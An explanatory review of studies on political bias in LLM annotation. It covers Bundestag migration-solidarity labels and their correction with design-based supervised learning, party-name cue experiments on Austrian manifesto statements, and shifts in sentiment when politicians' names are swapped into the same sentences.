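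The Left party's macro F1 depends on even fewer passages, since the humans found only two cases of anti-solidarity. The model gpt-oss found both but wrongly labeled seven other passages as anti-solidarity, so its F1 for that label is 0.36. This low score helps pull the party's macro F1 down to 0.378, although its weighted F1 is 0.829.

Weighted F1 also depends on the mix of labels. The Left party's passages are nearly all solidarity and the AfD's are mostly anti-solidarity. The CDU/CSU's passages are spread more evenly over the labels, which makes them harder to label, and GPT-5's weighted F1 is lowest for them. This difference could produce much of the agreement gap without any political bias.

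Neither score gives the direction of the errors, so the next table shows the signed error for anti-solidarity in percentage points.

| Party | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | +1.8 | +6.4 | +14.7 | +24.8 |
| Greens | 0.0 | +1.4 | +9.2 | +18.3 |
| SPD | +1.0 | +4.5 | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| FDP | +2.4 | +3.7 | 0.0 | +15.9 |
| CDU/CSU | +2.2 | −1.2 | −12.4 | −1.9 |
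| AfD | +8.3 | −7.4 | −6.6 | +1.7 |

Qwen labelled 29 of the Greens' 142 passages as anti-solidarity, while the human annotators labelled 3. For the Left party, Qwen labelled 29 of 109 passages as anti-solidarity and the annotators labelled 2. The share of passages that Qwen labelled as solidarity was also lower than the annotators' share, by 26.8 percentage points for the Greens and 33.0 for the Left party.

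Llama's error for the CDU/CSU (−12.4 points) is larger in magnitude than its error for the Greens (+9.2), although Kostikova and colleagues describe the errors for the CDU/CSU and the AfD as smaller or inconsistent in direction. Anyone who used Llama to compare the CDU/CSU with the Left party would underestimate the difference in hostility by 27 points.

GPT-5 labelled the same passages and got the anti-solidarity shares of the Greens and the Left party almost exactly right, so the speeches and the human labels cannot fully explain Qwen's errors. Either Qwen has a leaning that GPT-5 lacks, or it is worse at understanding these speeches.

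### Auditing the errors by hand

To find out what had gone wrong, Kostikova and colleagues read the 203 passages since 1990 that at least one of gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen had labelled anti-solidarity but the humans had not. Several models had often given the same passage this label, so there were 319 model labels to check.

| What the auditors concluded | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker was criticising the hostile view, not expressing it | 139 | A speaker mocks the AfD's outrage over child benefit |
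| The model made another clear mistake | 38 | A speaker accuses Turkey's government of threatening Europe with uncontrolled migration |
| The model's label was plausible | 142 | A speaker praises Australia for controlling its borders and helping "genuine refugees" |

At the start of the child benefit passage, the speaker says the AfD has uncovered "a scandal that is not actually a scandal at all", namely that foreigners' children receive German child benefit even in Poland or Romania. The speaker then mentions "Florida-Rolf", the tabloid nickname of a German whose welfare payments caused an outcry in 2003 because he lived in Miami. The speaker says Florida-Rolf is now ten years old, is called Andrzej or Bogdana, and is living it up in Warsaw or Bucharest at Germany's expense, and adds, "What an injustice!"

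The speaker is ridiculing the AfD, and the human label is solidarity. The model gpt-oss labeled the text anti-solidarity, with the explanation that the speaker denounces the payments as an injustice and a scandal. This explanation takes the irony literally and overlooks the plain statement that there was no scandal, though such explanations don't necessarily describe how a model arrived at its label.

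*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes a similar problem on social media. People *use* a phrase when they assert something with it, and *mention* it when they refer to the words themselves, for instance by quoting them. Posts that rebut hate speech or misinformation, known as counterspeech, often mention the claims they oppose, so a system that doesn't recognise the difference may classify them as harmful.

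In the Bundestag, this weakness affects some parties much more than others. The next table shows how many of each model's wrongly added anti-solidarity labels came from mistaking a view the speaker was criticising for the speaker's own.

| Party | gpt-oss-120B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 7 of 7 | 15 of 16 | 24 of 27 |
| Greens | 2 of 4 | 14 of 15 | 23 of 27 |
| SPD | 2 of 18 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 19 |
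| FDP | 2 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 16 |
| CDU/CSU | 0 of 29 | 0 of 19 | 2 of 29 |
| AfD | 1 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 12 |

The audit convincingly explains why Qwen and Llama overstated the hostility of the Greens and the Left party. They did so mainly because they confused the speaker's view with the view the speaker was attacking. A left-wing bias would more likely have made the models too generous to these parties. A bias against them is possible in principle, but the misreadings alone explain nearly all of the wrongly added labels.

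The auditors considered the models' labels plausible in 142 of the 319 disagreements (45%), so many of the models' apparent errors may be acceptable readings of ambiguous speeches. This judgment is uncertain because Kostikova and colleagues report no agreement score for the audit, and the auditors knew that every label they read contradicted the human one.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit counts the quotations that the models misread but not those they read correctly. Greens and Left party speakers may quote hostile views more often than others, for instance when they reply to the AfD, or the models may misread a larger share of their quotations. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find all the passages in which a speaker quotes a hostile view and compare the share misread for each party.

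Part of the necessary data already exists, because the student assistants marked where speakers stated their own position and where they referred to someone else's while labelling the speeches. Neither study used these marks in its analysis, though *Fine-Grained Detection of Solidarity for Women and Migrants* suggests giving them to LLMs as cues.

The prompt may have contributed to the misreadings. It instructed the models to count even slight expressions of anti-solidarity, whatever the main focus of the text, and a speech that quotes hostile rhetoric does contain such expressions. The human guidelines define a passage as mixed when *the speaker* expresses both support and opposition, whereas the prompt requires only that both occur in the same text. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss had the same instructions as Qwen but wrongly added only 4 anti-solidarity labels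 for the Greens, compared with Qwen's 27. A prompt that has the model first identify whose view each sentence expresses would be easy to test.

A larger gap is that the audit covers only hostility that the models wrongly added, not hostility that they missed. The number of missed cases can be calculated from the two previous tables. For example, Llama labelled 40 fewer CDU/CSU passages as anti-solidarity than the humans did, even though it wrongly added 19, so it must have missed 59. By the same calculation, the three audited models together missed 223 cases across the six parties and wrongly added 280. Of the missed cases, 127 came from the CDU/CSU and 44 from the AfD.

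Nobody has audited those 223 cases, and they could have several causes. Kostikova and colleagues note that in recent years CDU/CSU and FDP speakers have mostly discussed migration in legalistic terms, such as regulation and control. They also found that the models label indirect positions "none" too often, so polite or technical hostility would be easy to miss. Llama also uses the "mixed" label more readily than the other models, and may have applied it to some of the CDU/CSU's hostile passages. But the figures are equally consistent with a model that judges a mainstream conservative party leniently.

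The AfD errors are even harder to interpret because their direction depends on the model. GPT-5 labelled ten more AfD passages as anti-solidarity than the humans did and Qwen two more, while gpt-oss labelled nine fewer and Llama eight fewer. All four labelled the same speeches, so the disagreement comes from the models and doesn't suggest a shared leaning. GPT-5 might still judge the AfD too harshly, since its error for that party is by far its largest, or it might have correctly recognised hostility that the humans labelled as mixed or none. The audit can't show which explanation is right because it did not include GPT-5.

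The models rarely made the opposite mistake of labelling AfD speakers as supportive of migrants. Llama labelled ten AfD passages as solidarity, gpt-oss seven, GPT-5 three and Qwen none. AfD speakers presumably quote their opponents too, so hostile words may influence the models more than friendly ones. Or AfD speakers may surround such quotations with enough hostility to make their position obvious.

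### Correcting the totals with design-based supervised learning

A researcher can measure how often each party expresses anti-solidarity without knowing why a model makes mistakes, by estimating how far the mistakes distort the total. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this, design-based supervised learning (DSL), which combines model labels for every text with human labels for a random sample.

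1. One or more models label all the texts.
2. Researchers draw a random sample in which each text has a known probability *π* of being included, and humans label the sample.
3. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the LLM labels and from facts such as the party or decade. Its prediction for a text is *g*. As in Chatterjee's analysis of news articles, the prediction for each text comes from a version trained on other texts.
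4. Each text receives a corrected score, and the researchers use these scores in their analysis:

corrected score = *g* + (*R* ÷ *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

*Y* is the human label, 1 for anti-solidarity and 0 for anything else. *R* is 1 if the text is in the human sample and 0 otherwise. The prediction error is therefore corrected only for texts in the sample, and the rest keep their predicted scores. Dividing each correction by *π* makes it also account for similar texts that no human read.

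Suppose a party gave 1,000 speeches and a model labels 120 of them anti-solidarity. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *g* be the model's label, 1 or 0. Humans read 100 of the speeches, chosen at random, so *π* is 0.1. They reject 10 of the model's anti-solidarity labels and find 1 anti-solidarity speech that it missed.

| Invented example | Calculation | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Model's anti-solidarity labels | 120 × 1 | +120 |
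| Labels the humans reject | 10 × (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 | −100 |
| Case the model missed | 1 × (1 − 0) ÷ 0.1 | +10 |
| **Corrected total** | | **30** |

The estimate falls from 12% to 3%. The method works because a text enters the sample with probability *π* and its correction is divided by *π*. The correction therefore averages exactly *Y* − *g* over all possible samples. Adding this to the prediction *g* gives *Y*, the human label, so DSL removes the bias from the average even if the model's labels are very poor or their errors are political.

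The corrected score of a single speech has no meaning by itself. In the example, a speech whose label the humans reject has a score of 1 − 10 = −9. DSL can be used to correct a party's total, but not to decide whether a platform should remove a particular post.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals calculated from labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on existing collections of texts, with 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, an LLM with 77.6% accuracy gave estimates of the share of texts in a category that were off by 9.0 points on average, and DSL reduced this bias to zero.

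But most of that improvement came from the human labels. The 100 human labels alone also gave an unbiased estimate, with a typical error of 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for DSL. The LLM's labels add less when the model is less accurate. On a toxicity task where the LLM was right only 56.6% of the time, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.9.

### The corrected estimates for each party

Kostikova and colleagues applied DSL to the votes of gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen. If two of the three chose solidarity and one chose mixed, the passage counted as two-thirds solidarity and one-third mixed. They treated the annotators' votes in the same way, which preserves disagreement instead of forcing it into one label. These are their estimates of anti-solidarity from 2009 to 2025:

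| Party | Passages | Uncorrected | DSL | DSL without Qwen | DSL with gpt-oss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 2,812 | 12.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Greens | 2,335 | 9.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SPD | 3,956 | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| FDP | 1,473 | 13.9% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CDU/CSU | 6,365 | 20.8% | 27.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% |
| AfD | 2,763 | 77.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 82.5% |

DSL lowers the estimates for the Greens, the Left party and the FDP, where Qwen had found too much hostility. It raises them for the CDU/CSU and the AfD, which fits the many cases the models missed in those parties' speeches. The uncorrected labels had made the parties look more alike than they are, with the Left party and the AfD 65 points apart before the correction and 81 points apart after it.

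The results for the Greens, the Left party and the FDP change by less than one point without Qwen, or with gpt-oss alone (last two columns). This suggests that these results don't depend much on the choice of model, but the comparisons don't confirm them independently, because all three corrections use the same human-labelled passages.

The misread quotations could also affect the study's main historical finding, a rise in anti-solidarity since 2015. In the DSL estimates, anti-solidarity exceeded solidarity in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025. The audit found that 11.3% of the models' anti-solidarity labels since 2015 were clearly wrong. When Kostikova and colleagues reduced each year's estimate by that proportion, anti-solidarity still exceeded solidarity in all of those years except 2018. This test is crude, because it assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the years and does not account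 for hostility that the models missed. However, it may also subtract too much, because DSL may already have corrected these errors, so misread quotations probably did not create the rise.

### Where the correction is weak

DSL needs a complete collection of texts before human labelling begins, a random sample from it, and a known, nonzero chance of selection for every text. Kostikova and colleagues calculate this chance for each decade as the share of passages that humans labelled, which is valid if the selection within each decade was random.

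The corrected party estimates also rest on few human labels. Only 543 of the passages from 2009 to 2025 with a known party have one. Even in the labelled passages going back to 1990, humans found only three cases of anti-solidarity from the Greens and two from the Left party. One more case would raise the human share for either party by nearly one percentage point, which is large relative to the corrected estimates of 1.4% and 2.1%. The study gives no margins of error for these estimates.

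Kostikova and colleagues tested how stable DSL is over time. In each of 300 repetitions, they hid about 80% of the human labels, estimated each label's share per decade from the rest, and compared the results with the full set. DSL cut the typical error from 7.7 to 4.2 points for the four main labels and from 8.6 to 4.0 for the finer labels. They did not repeat the test by party, because too few labelled passages would have remained in each group.

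DSL worked least well for rare labels. One of the finer labels, rejection of migrants because of their cultural differences, applies to only 0.5% of passages. In decades where it occurred, 47% of the samples contained no case of it, so they had no examples to base a correction on. DSL also slightly worsened the estimates for "mixed", raising the typical error from 2.4 points to 2.9, because the uncorrected labels already followed the human trend well. In small groups, DSL can produce impossible estimates, such as −1.14 mixed passages for the Communist Party between 1949 and 1957.

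DSL moves every estimate towards the human labels, whether or not those labels are right, and Egami and colleagues list this among its limitations. Nakamura and colleagues calculate bounds instead of choosing one true label. Kostikova and colleagues argue that annotator bias would have to be uniform across their assistants to distort the results, and they do not observe such uniformity. But if all the assistants judged AfD speakers a little too harshly, comparing the assistants with one another would not reveal it, and the DSL estimate for the AfD would be too high.

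## The same policy statement with different party names

Parties in the Bundestag say different things, so their speeches alone can't show whether a model reacts to the party itself. To test this, researchers keep a statement's wording the same and change only the party name attached to it. They call this name a party cue. In experiments, LLMs judged the same statements about immigration as more supportive of it when they carried a left-wing party's name, and more hostile to it when they carried a far-right party's name. Ideology here means the leaning of the party or person named as the author, even if someone else wrote the text.

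### Ten human coders

Researchers first ran the experiment on people, with the 200 Austrian manifesto statements about immigration. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language from the statements, which date from 1986 to 2013. They then gave each statement one of four party names, or none, at random. For example, one statement had these five versions:

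| Party named | Statement |
|---|---|
| None | We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy. |
| Greens (left) | We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy. |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | We Social Democrats stand for a modern and objective immigration policy. |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | We Christian Democrats stand for a modern and objective immigration policy. |
| FPÖ (far right) | We Freedomites stand for a modern and objective immigration policy. |

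The Greens wrote the original statement, according to Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix, so the last three versions name the wrong party.

Each of the ten coders saw every statement once, under one of the five conditions, and labelled its stance as positive, negative or neutral.

Only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ had a detectable effect. The Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points, mostly by turning neutral labels into positive ones. The FPÖ's name made the labels more negative. (The article's abstract describes the FPÖ effect the wrong way round, but the regression results are clear.)

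### The same test with four models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated the experiment in *LLMs as annotators*, the published version of their 2024 preprint. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Each model labelled all 200 statements under all five conditions, because a model can judge each version without remembering the others, while a person would recognise the repeated statement. Each model did this ten times. The main analysis uses the most frequent label for each statement in each condition, which gives 1,000 labels per model.

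To estimate the effect of each name, the researchers used an ordered logistic regression. This method assumes that each statement has a score on a hidden scale from hostile to supportive. One boundary on the scale separates negative from neutral, and another separates neutral from positive. A party name moves the score up or down by a fixed amount. Labels also vary for reasons that the regression does not capture, so the score determines only how likely each label is:

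chance of "positive" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(upper boundary − score))

In the simplest version, a statement without a party name has a score of 0 and the upper boundary is 0.33, so it has a 42% chance of a positive label. The Greens' name adds 0.56 to the score, which raises that chance to 56%. The next table shows how each name changes the chance of each label, in percentage points. The ÖVP row and the FPÖ's neutral figure are calculated from the published results.

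| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| ÖVP | about −2 | about 0 | about +2 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

Unlike the human coders, the models also reacted to the centre parties. The SPÖ effect is statistically significant in every version of the regression, while the ÖVP effect is significant only in versions that account for differences between statements.

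These shifts could seriously distort a comparison of parties. The models are about 30 points more likely to label the same statement positive when it carries the Greens' name than when it carries the FPÖ's.

A positive label means that a statement favours immigration, not that the statement or its party is good. A model with no political preference could produce the same pattern if it had learned which parties usually support immigration, so the results don't show that the models prefer the Greens to the FPÖ.

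### Agreement with the human coders

The party names also affected how well GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when the statements carried the SPÖ's name and 0.37 when they carried the FPÖ's. The statements were identical, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

When a statement carried the FPÖ's name, GPT-4o was 24.9 points more likely to label it negative than the human coders, who had also seen party names. Part of that difference may be unrelated to the party, because OpenAI's models also gave more negative labels than humans when no party was named.

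The two Llama models agreed with the human coders about equally well whichever party name was attached, even though the names changed the models' labels. The human labels shifted in the same direction, which can keep agreement steady. If the human coders also saw the party names, equal agreement across parties is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the names.

### Whether party names influence models more than people

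Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In their 2024 preprint, they supported this by comparing the effect of the Greens' name on positive labels, which was 22 points for humans and 45.6 points for models. The published article keeps the conclusion but omits the 45.6-point figure.

The 45.6 and the 13.9 in the table above come from the same labels, but the regression behind the 45.6 gives each statement its own starting point on the hidden scale. The percentages below follow from the published coefficients.

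| | One starting point for all statements | A starting point for each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the score by the Greens' name | 0.56 | 2.19 |
| Upper boundary | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| Chance of "positive" without a party name | 42% | 14% |
| Chance of "positive" with the Greens' name | 56% | 60% |
| **Reported effect** | **13.9 points** | **45.6 points** |

The larger figure is for a statement near the middle of the scale, which the models would label neutral 77% of the time if it had no party name. A small shift in the models' judgment is enough to change that label to positive. The smaller figure is closer to an average over all 200 statements, many of which are so clearly supportive or hostile that a party name rarely changes the label.

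The human figure of 22 points also comes from a regression that accounts for differences between statements, so the model figure of 45.6 is the better comparison. Comparing the 22 with the model figure of 13.9 would wrongly suggest that party names influence models less than they influence people.

Even the better comparison may exaggerate the difference between models and people, because this type of regression measures a party name's effect relative to the unexplained variation. Ten people who interpret statements differently produce more of that variation than four models whose repeated answers have been reduced to one label each, so the same influence can look larger in the models.

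The difference between models and humans is also uncertain for the centre-right ÖVP. In the regression with a separate starting point for each statement, the party's name lowers the models' score by 0.37. The human estimate is a drop of 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so the true human effect could be as large as the models'. The difference is clearer for the SPÖ, whose name adds 1.03 to the models' score and almost nothing to the humans'.

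Individual label changes offer some further evidence. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the SPÖ's name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human labels moved from neutral to positive and to negative about equally often, as one would expect if the name had no effect and the coders disagreed.

When statements that were already negative without a party name carried the FPÖ's name, all four models labelled nearly 100% of them negative, compared with 80% for humans. Some of that difference must come from disagreement between people, because no coder saw the same statement twice. The evidence that party names influence the models more consistently than they influence people is good, but the claim that the influence is twice as strong is doubtful.

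### When the effect appears

When Vallejo Vera and Driggers instructed the models not to take the party into account, the party names still changed the labels. The shift towards positive labels under the names of the Greens and the SPÖ grew slightly. Removing party names from the texts is more reliable, though a model may still infer the party from the vocabulary.

The effect also depends on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. No party's name had a distinct effect on the labels, but naming any party led GPT-3.5 to give more negative labels and GPT-4o to give fewer.

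This suggests that a party's name matters when the party has a well-known position on the issue. A general dislike of the FPÖ is a less likely explanation, since it should affect the models' judgments on other subjects as well.

### Whether using the party name is a mistake

People reasonably use what they know about a speaker to interpret an unclear remark. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which could be a promise of help or a threat. A statement in the Austrian collection describes law-abiding citizens of all countries as welcome guests in Austria. This sounds like an invitation when it comes from the Greens, but "guests" could imply that the visitors are expected to leave when the statement comes from the FPÖ.

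Whether an annotator should use this knowledge depends on the codebook. The question in the Austrian instructions is about "this statement", which suggests that only the words count, but coders aren't told to disregard the party.

Relying on the party's name is especially risky in research that compares parties. Suppose the FPÖ softened its immigration policy. A model that used the party's reputation to interpret its new manifesto might label the softer statements as hostile and miss the change. The research would then partly reproduce the model's existing associations with the party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that context can improve labels if the model's assumptions are correct, but point out that researchers usually can't find out what those assumptions are.

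Human coders draw on more than the wording of a statement, even when no party is named. One statement proposes an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needs and what qualifications they should have. The models labelled it neutral, while the humans labelled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the humans recognised a familiar theme of anti-immigration politics. If the codebook covers only the wording, the models' label may be the better one, even though it counts as an error when compared with the human labels.

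Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source of a claim is not automatically neutral. A claim's source can be evidence when the reader can't check the claim directly, for example when a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, contrary to its usual position. But Loi also argues that an evaluator should judge separately whether the source would plausibly make the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is.

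Annotators could similarly separate the stance of the words from the party's probable meaning by labelling each text twice, first without the party name and then with it. The difference between the two labels would show how much the name affected the judgment. To find out whether the name made the labels more accurate, researchers would have to add the real party's name. The Austrian experiment can't show this because it assigned the names at random.

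### Stated authors from different countries

An author's stated nationality can have a similar effect to a party name. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, 4,800 in total. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. Each statement appeared with no author, with a person as the author (of unstated nationality or from China, France or the United States), or with an LLM as the author.

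When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a model that wrote statements and a model that rated them. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 points. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok's by 14.2.

DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a statement calling for the recognition of Taiwan as an independent state when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

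Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias. For the Taiwan example, Loi proposes the narrower explanation that the model reacted to a mismatch between the stated author and the position. Two other results support this explanation. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a similar statement about Taiwan at 50% when no author was named and 0% when told that DeepSeek itself had written it. On the war in Gaza, it agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with the same statements without a named author.

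A mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. International relations is one of eight topic groups. If the groups are the same size, DeepSeek's agreement must have fallen by an average of about 3.6 points in the other seven, where a Chinese author's expected position is often less obvious.

The comparison with the Austrian experiment is limited because the models rated their own agreement instead of labelling a text's stance. A party name can move a stance label closer to the party's usual position. In the Taiwan example, the agreement rating fell because the position did not fit the author it was attributed to.

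### Results from newer models

Several studies from 2026 test newer models, but none repeats the Austrian labelling task. The closest is *The Argument and the Letterhead*, which Loi summarises in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. Loi attributed the same six short policy arguments to different parties and advocacy groups, and collected 2,976 ratings of their strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, from five chat models and one specialised evaluator.

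The following ratings are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. CODEPINK is an American anti-war group, and the College Republicans are a conservative student organisation.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| For civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The argument that one would not expect from CODEPINK received a much lower rating under CODEPINK's name than under the College Republicans' name. A general preference for the College Republicans would not explain this, because it would have raised their ratings for both arguments by a similar amount. A mismatch between source and argument is a plausible explanation, but Loi notes that the sources may also differ in familiarity and perceived expertise. The test has no version without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the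 College Republicans' name raised it.

The effect of the source also depended on the argument for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o showed only small source effects, although party names had clearly changed its labels in the Austrian experiment. A model's sensitivity to names in one task therefore does not reliably predict its sensitivity in another.

Some source labels have little effect on newer models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Labels described the comments as written by a human, by AI or by both. People rated the logic of flawed comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the comments were labeled as human-written, compared with 2.40 without a label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

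The researchers chose the comments to be politically neutral, and the labels "human" and "AI" don't imply a political position. The result is therefore compatible with models reacting mainly to sources whose views they can predict.

When models take a position themselves, their reactions to party names don't always follow a left-right pattern. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on parliamentary motions attributed to different parties or to none. The small model Mistral-7B was less supportive of motions attributed to almost any Norwegian party, but Dutch and Spanish party names had little such effect. The Norwegian model NorskGPT was more supportive of motions attributed to the left-wing party SV, but less supportive of those attributed to the far-left party R or the centre-right party H.

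A model can also judge a politician on outdated information. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b play 791 fictional people reading 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders. The model was given each post both without an author and under each leader's name, and each time chose whether the fictional person would reject it (−1), feel neutral (0) or support it (+1).

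Average support fell by 0.10 when the statement was attributed to the centre-left prime minister Pedro Sánchez or the centre-right leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 when it was attributed to the far-right leader Santiago Abascal. Sánchez's name lowered support least among fictional people on the left, and Feijóo's lowered it least among those on the right.

The model's task was to imitate people, who also respond to names, so these reactions may not be errors. Yeste and colleagues therefore compared the results with 48 Spanish opinion surveys from 2022 to 2026. In every survey up to June 2024, when the model's training data ends, the left-wing, centrist and right-wing fictional people ranked the leaders in the same order as the corresponding groups of real respondents. From 2025 the match weakened among people on the right. A model that uses a politician's name as context may therefore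 be relying on an outdated reputation.

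## Sentiment and stance towards named politicians

A politician's name can change the label a model gives a text, much as a party's name can. In this section, ideology means the leaning of the politician a text is about or, in studies of stance, the side the text takes. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu inserted different politicians' names into the same news sentences and had seven LLMs label the sentiment towards each politician (*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, 2025). On average, the labels were more negative for politicians on the right or far right.

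Target-oriented sentiment classification means deciding whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral towards one person it names. For example, a news sentence containing the phrase "all Merkel has to offer Monti's Italy is words" is negative towards the German chancellor Angela Merkel, but not towards the Italian prime minister Mario Monti.

Stance detection means deciding whether a text favours or opposes a target. In one post from *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset from the social network Bluesky, the writer says they hate Kamala Harris but will vote for her because her government would be easier to deal with than Donald Trump's. The sentiment towards Harris is negative, but the vote supports her. The LLM DeepSeek-Chat-v3 labelled the post as favouring Harris, while the human label was "neither".

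### The same sentence with 1,319 names

Elbouanani and colleagues took 450 sentences from European news, 150 for each of the three sentiment labels. They left out sentences that only fit one politician, such as those mentioning an office, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries. They sorted the politicians by party into seven groups from far left to far right, plus an eighth for "big tent" parties.

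Each of the seven models labelled every combination of sentence and name in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This produced 593,550 labels per model in each language, or nearly 25 million in total. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

If a model judges only the wording, changing the name should not change the label. The researchers measure how often it does with entropy, which is zero when all the labels for a sentence are the same and grows as they become more mixed:

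*H* = −Σ *p* × log *p*

inconsistency = average of *H* over all sentences

Here *p* is the share of names for which the model gives a particular label, and the sum runs over the three labels. The next table applies the formula to a sentence from the paper, "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." The labels in the table are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2.

| Name inserted for X | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
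|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern (centre-left) | positive | positive | neutral |
| Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) | positive | positive | positive |
| Angela Merkel (centre-right) | positive | positive | positive |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | positive | neutral | positive |
| **Entropy** | **0** | **0.81** | **0.81** |

For models 2 and 3, three quarters of the labels are positive and one quarter neutral, so the entropy is −(0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25) = 0.81. The two models get the same score even though model 2 rates Le Pen less positively and model 3 rates Ardern less positively. Inconsistency therefore shows that the name affects the label, but not which side benefits. To find that out, the researchers compared the average sentiment for each political group.

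Neither calculation needs human labels. But a model that answered "positive" to everything would have an inconsistency of zero, so the researchers also report accuracy, which does need them. People labeled the original sentences, and the accuracy figures assume that those labels stay correct when another name replaces the original.

### Results by political group, language and model

On average across all models, politicians of the left, centre-left and centre received more positive labels than the average politician in every language, while those of the right and far right received more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

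Ratings do not change steadily from left to right. In the paper's significance tests for English, Llama 3-70B rated far-left politicians below those on the left and about the same as those on the centre-right. Mistral-7B rated the centre-right about as highly as the left, and higher than the far left. Ratings of the left and the far right did not differ significantly for Mistral-7B in Chinese and Arabic, or for Qwen-7B in Arabic.

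Some individual scores were far from the average. Adolf Hitler scored −0.81, Joseph Stalin −0.34, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23, while John F. Kennedy scored +0.13 and Jacinda Ardern +0.12. A few notorious names can't explain the group results. If the eight groups are about equal in size, each has about 165 members, so Hitler's score lowers his group's average by only about 0.005.

Larger models showed stronger differences. Llama 3-8B had no significant negative tendency towards the far right in Arabic, but Llama 3-70B did. Qwen-72B's labels were also more consistent across languages than Qwen-7B's. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the patterns in their training data. Larger models may simply contain more information about these politicians, including what newspapers usually write about them. Cohere's multilingual model Aya-Expanse-32B showed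 clear differences even in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, possibly because much of its training data was translated from English.

The prompt may have added to these differences. It contained nine labelled example sentences, and all three negative ones were about politicians right of centre, two about Merkel and one about Le Pen. The Le Pen sentence says only that two candidates will court voters who backed her views, so a model could learn from it that Le Pen's name is a negative signal. The researchers found similar patterns when they changed the answer format, but that does not rule out that the examples influenced the results. Repeating the test with the political sides reversed in the examples would show how much the examples matter.

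### Invented names

As a control, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matching the real person's gender, birth year and country. With the invented names, the models' labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, and the differences between political groups largely disappeared. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by the institute where the researchers work, reports that bias fell by half.

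The remaining differences partly follow gender and origin. Invented female names averaged +0.03 and invented male names −0.01. Men make up 90% of the far-right politicians in the study, compared with 75% of all the politicians. Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. One of the lowest scores was −0.057, for "Vladimir Antonov", which is much closer to zero than the scores of Le Pen and Trump.

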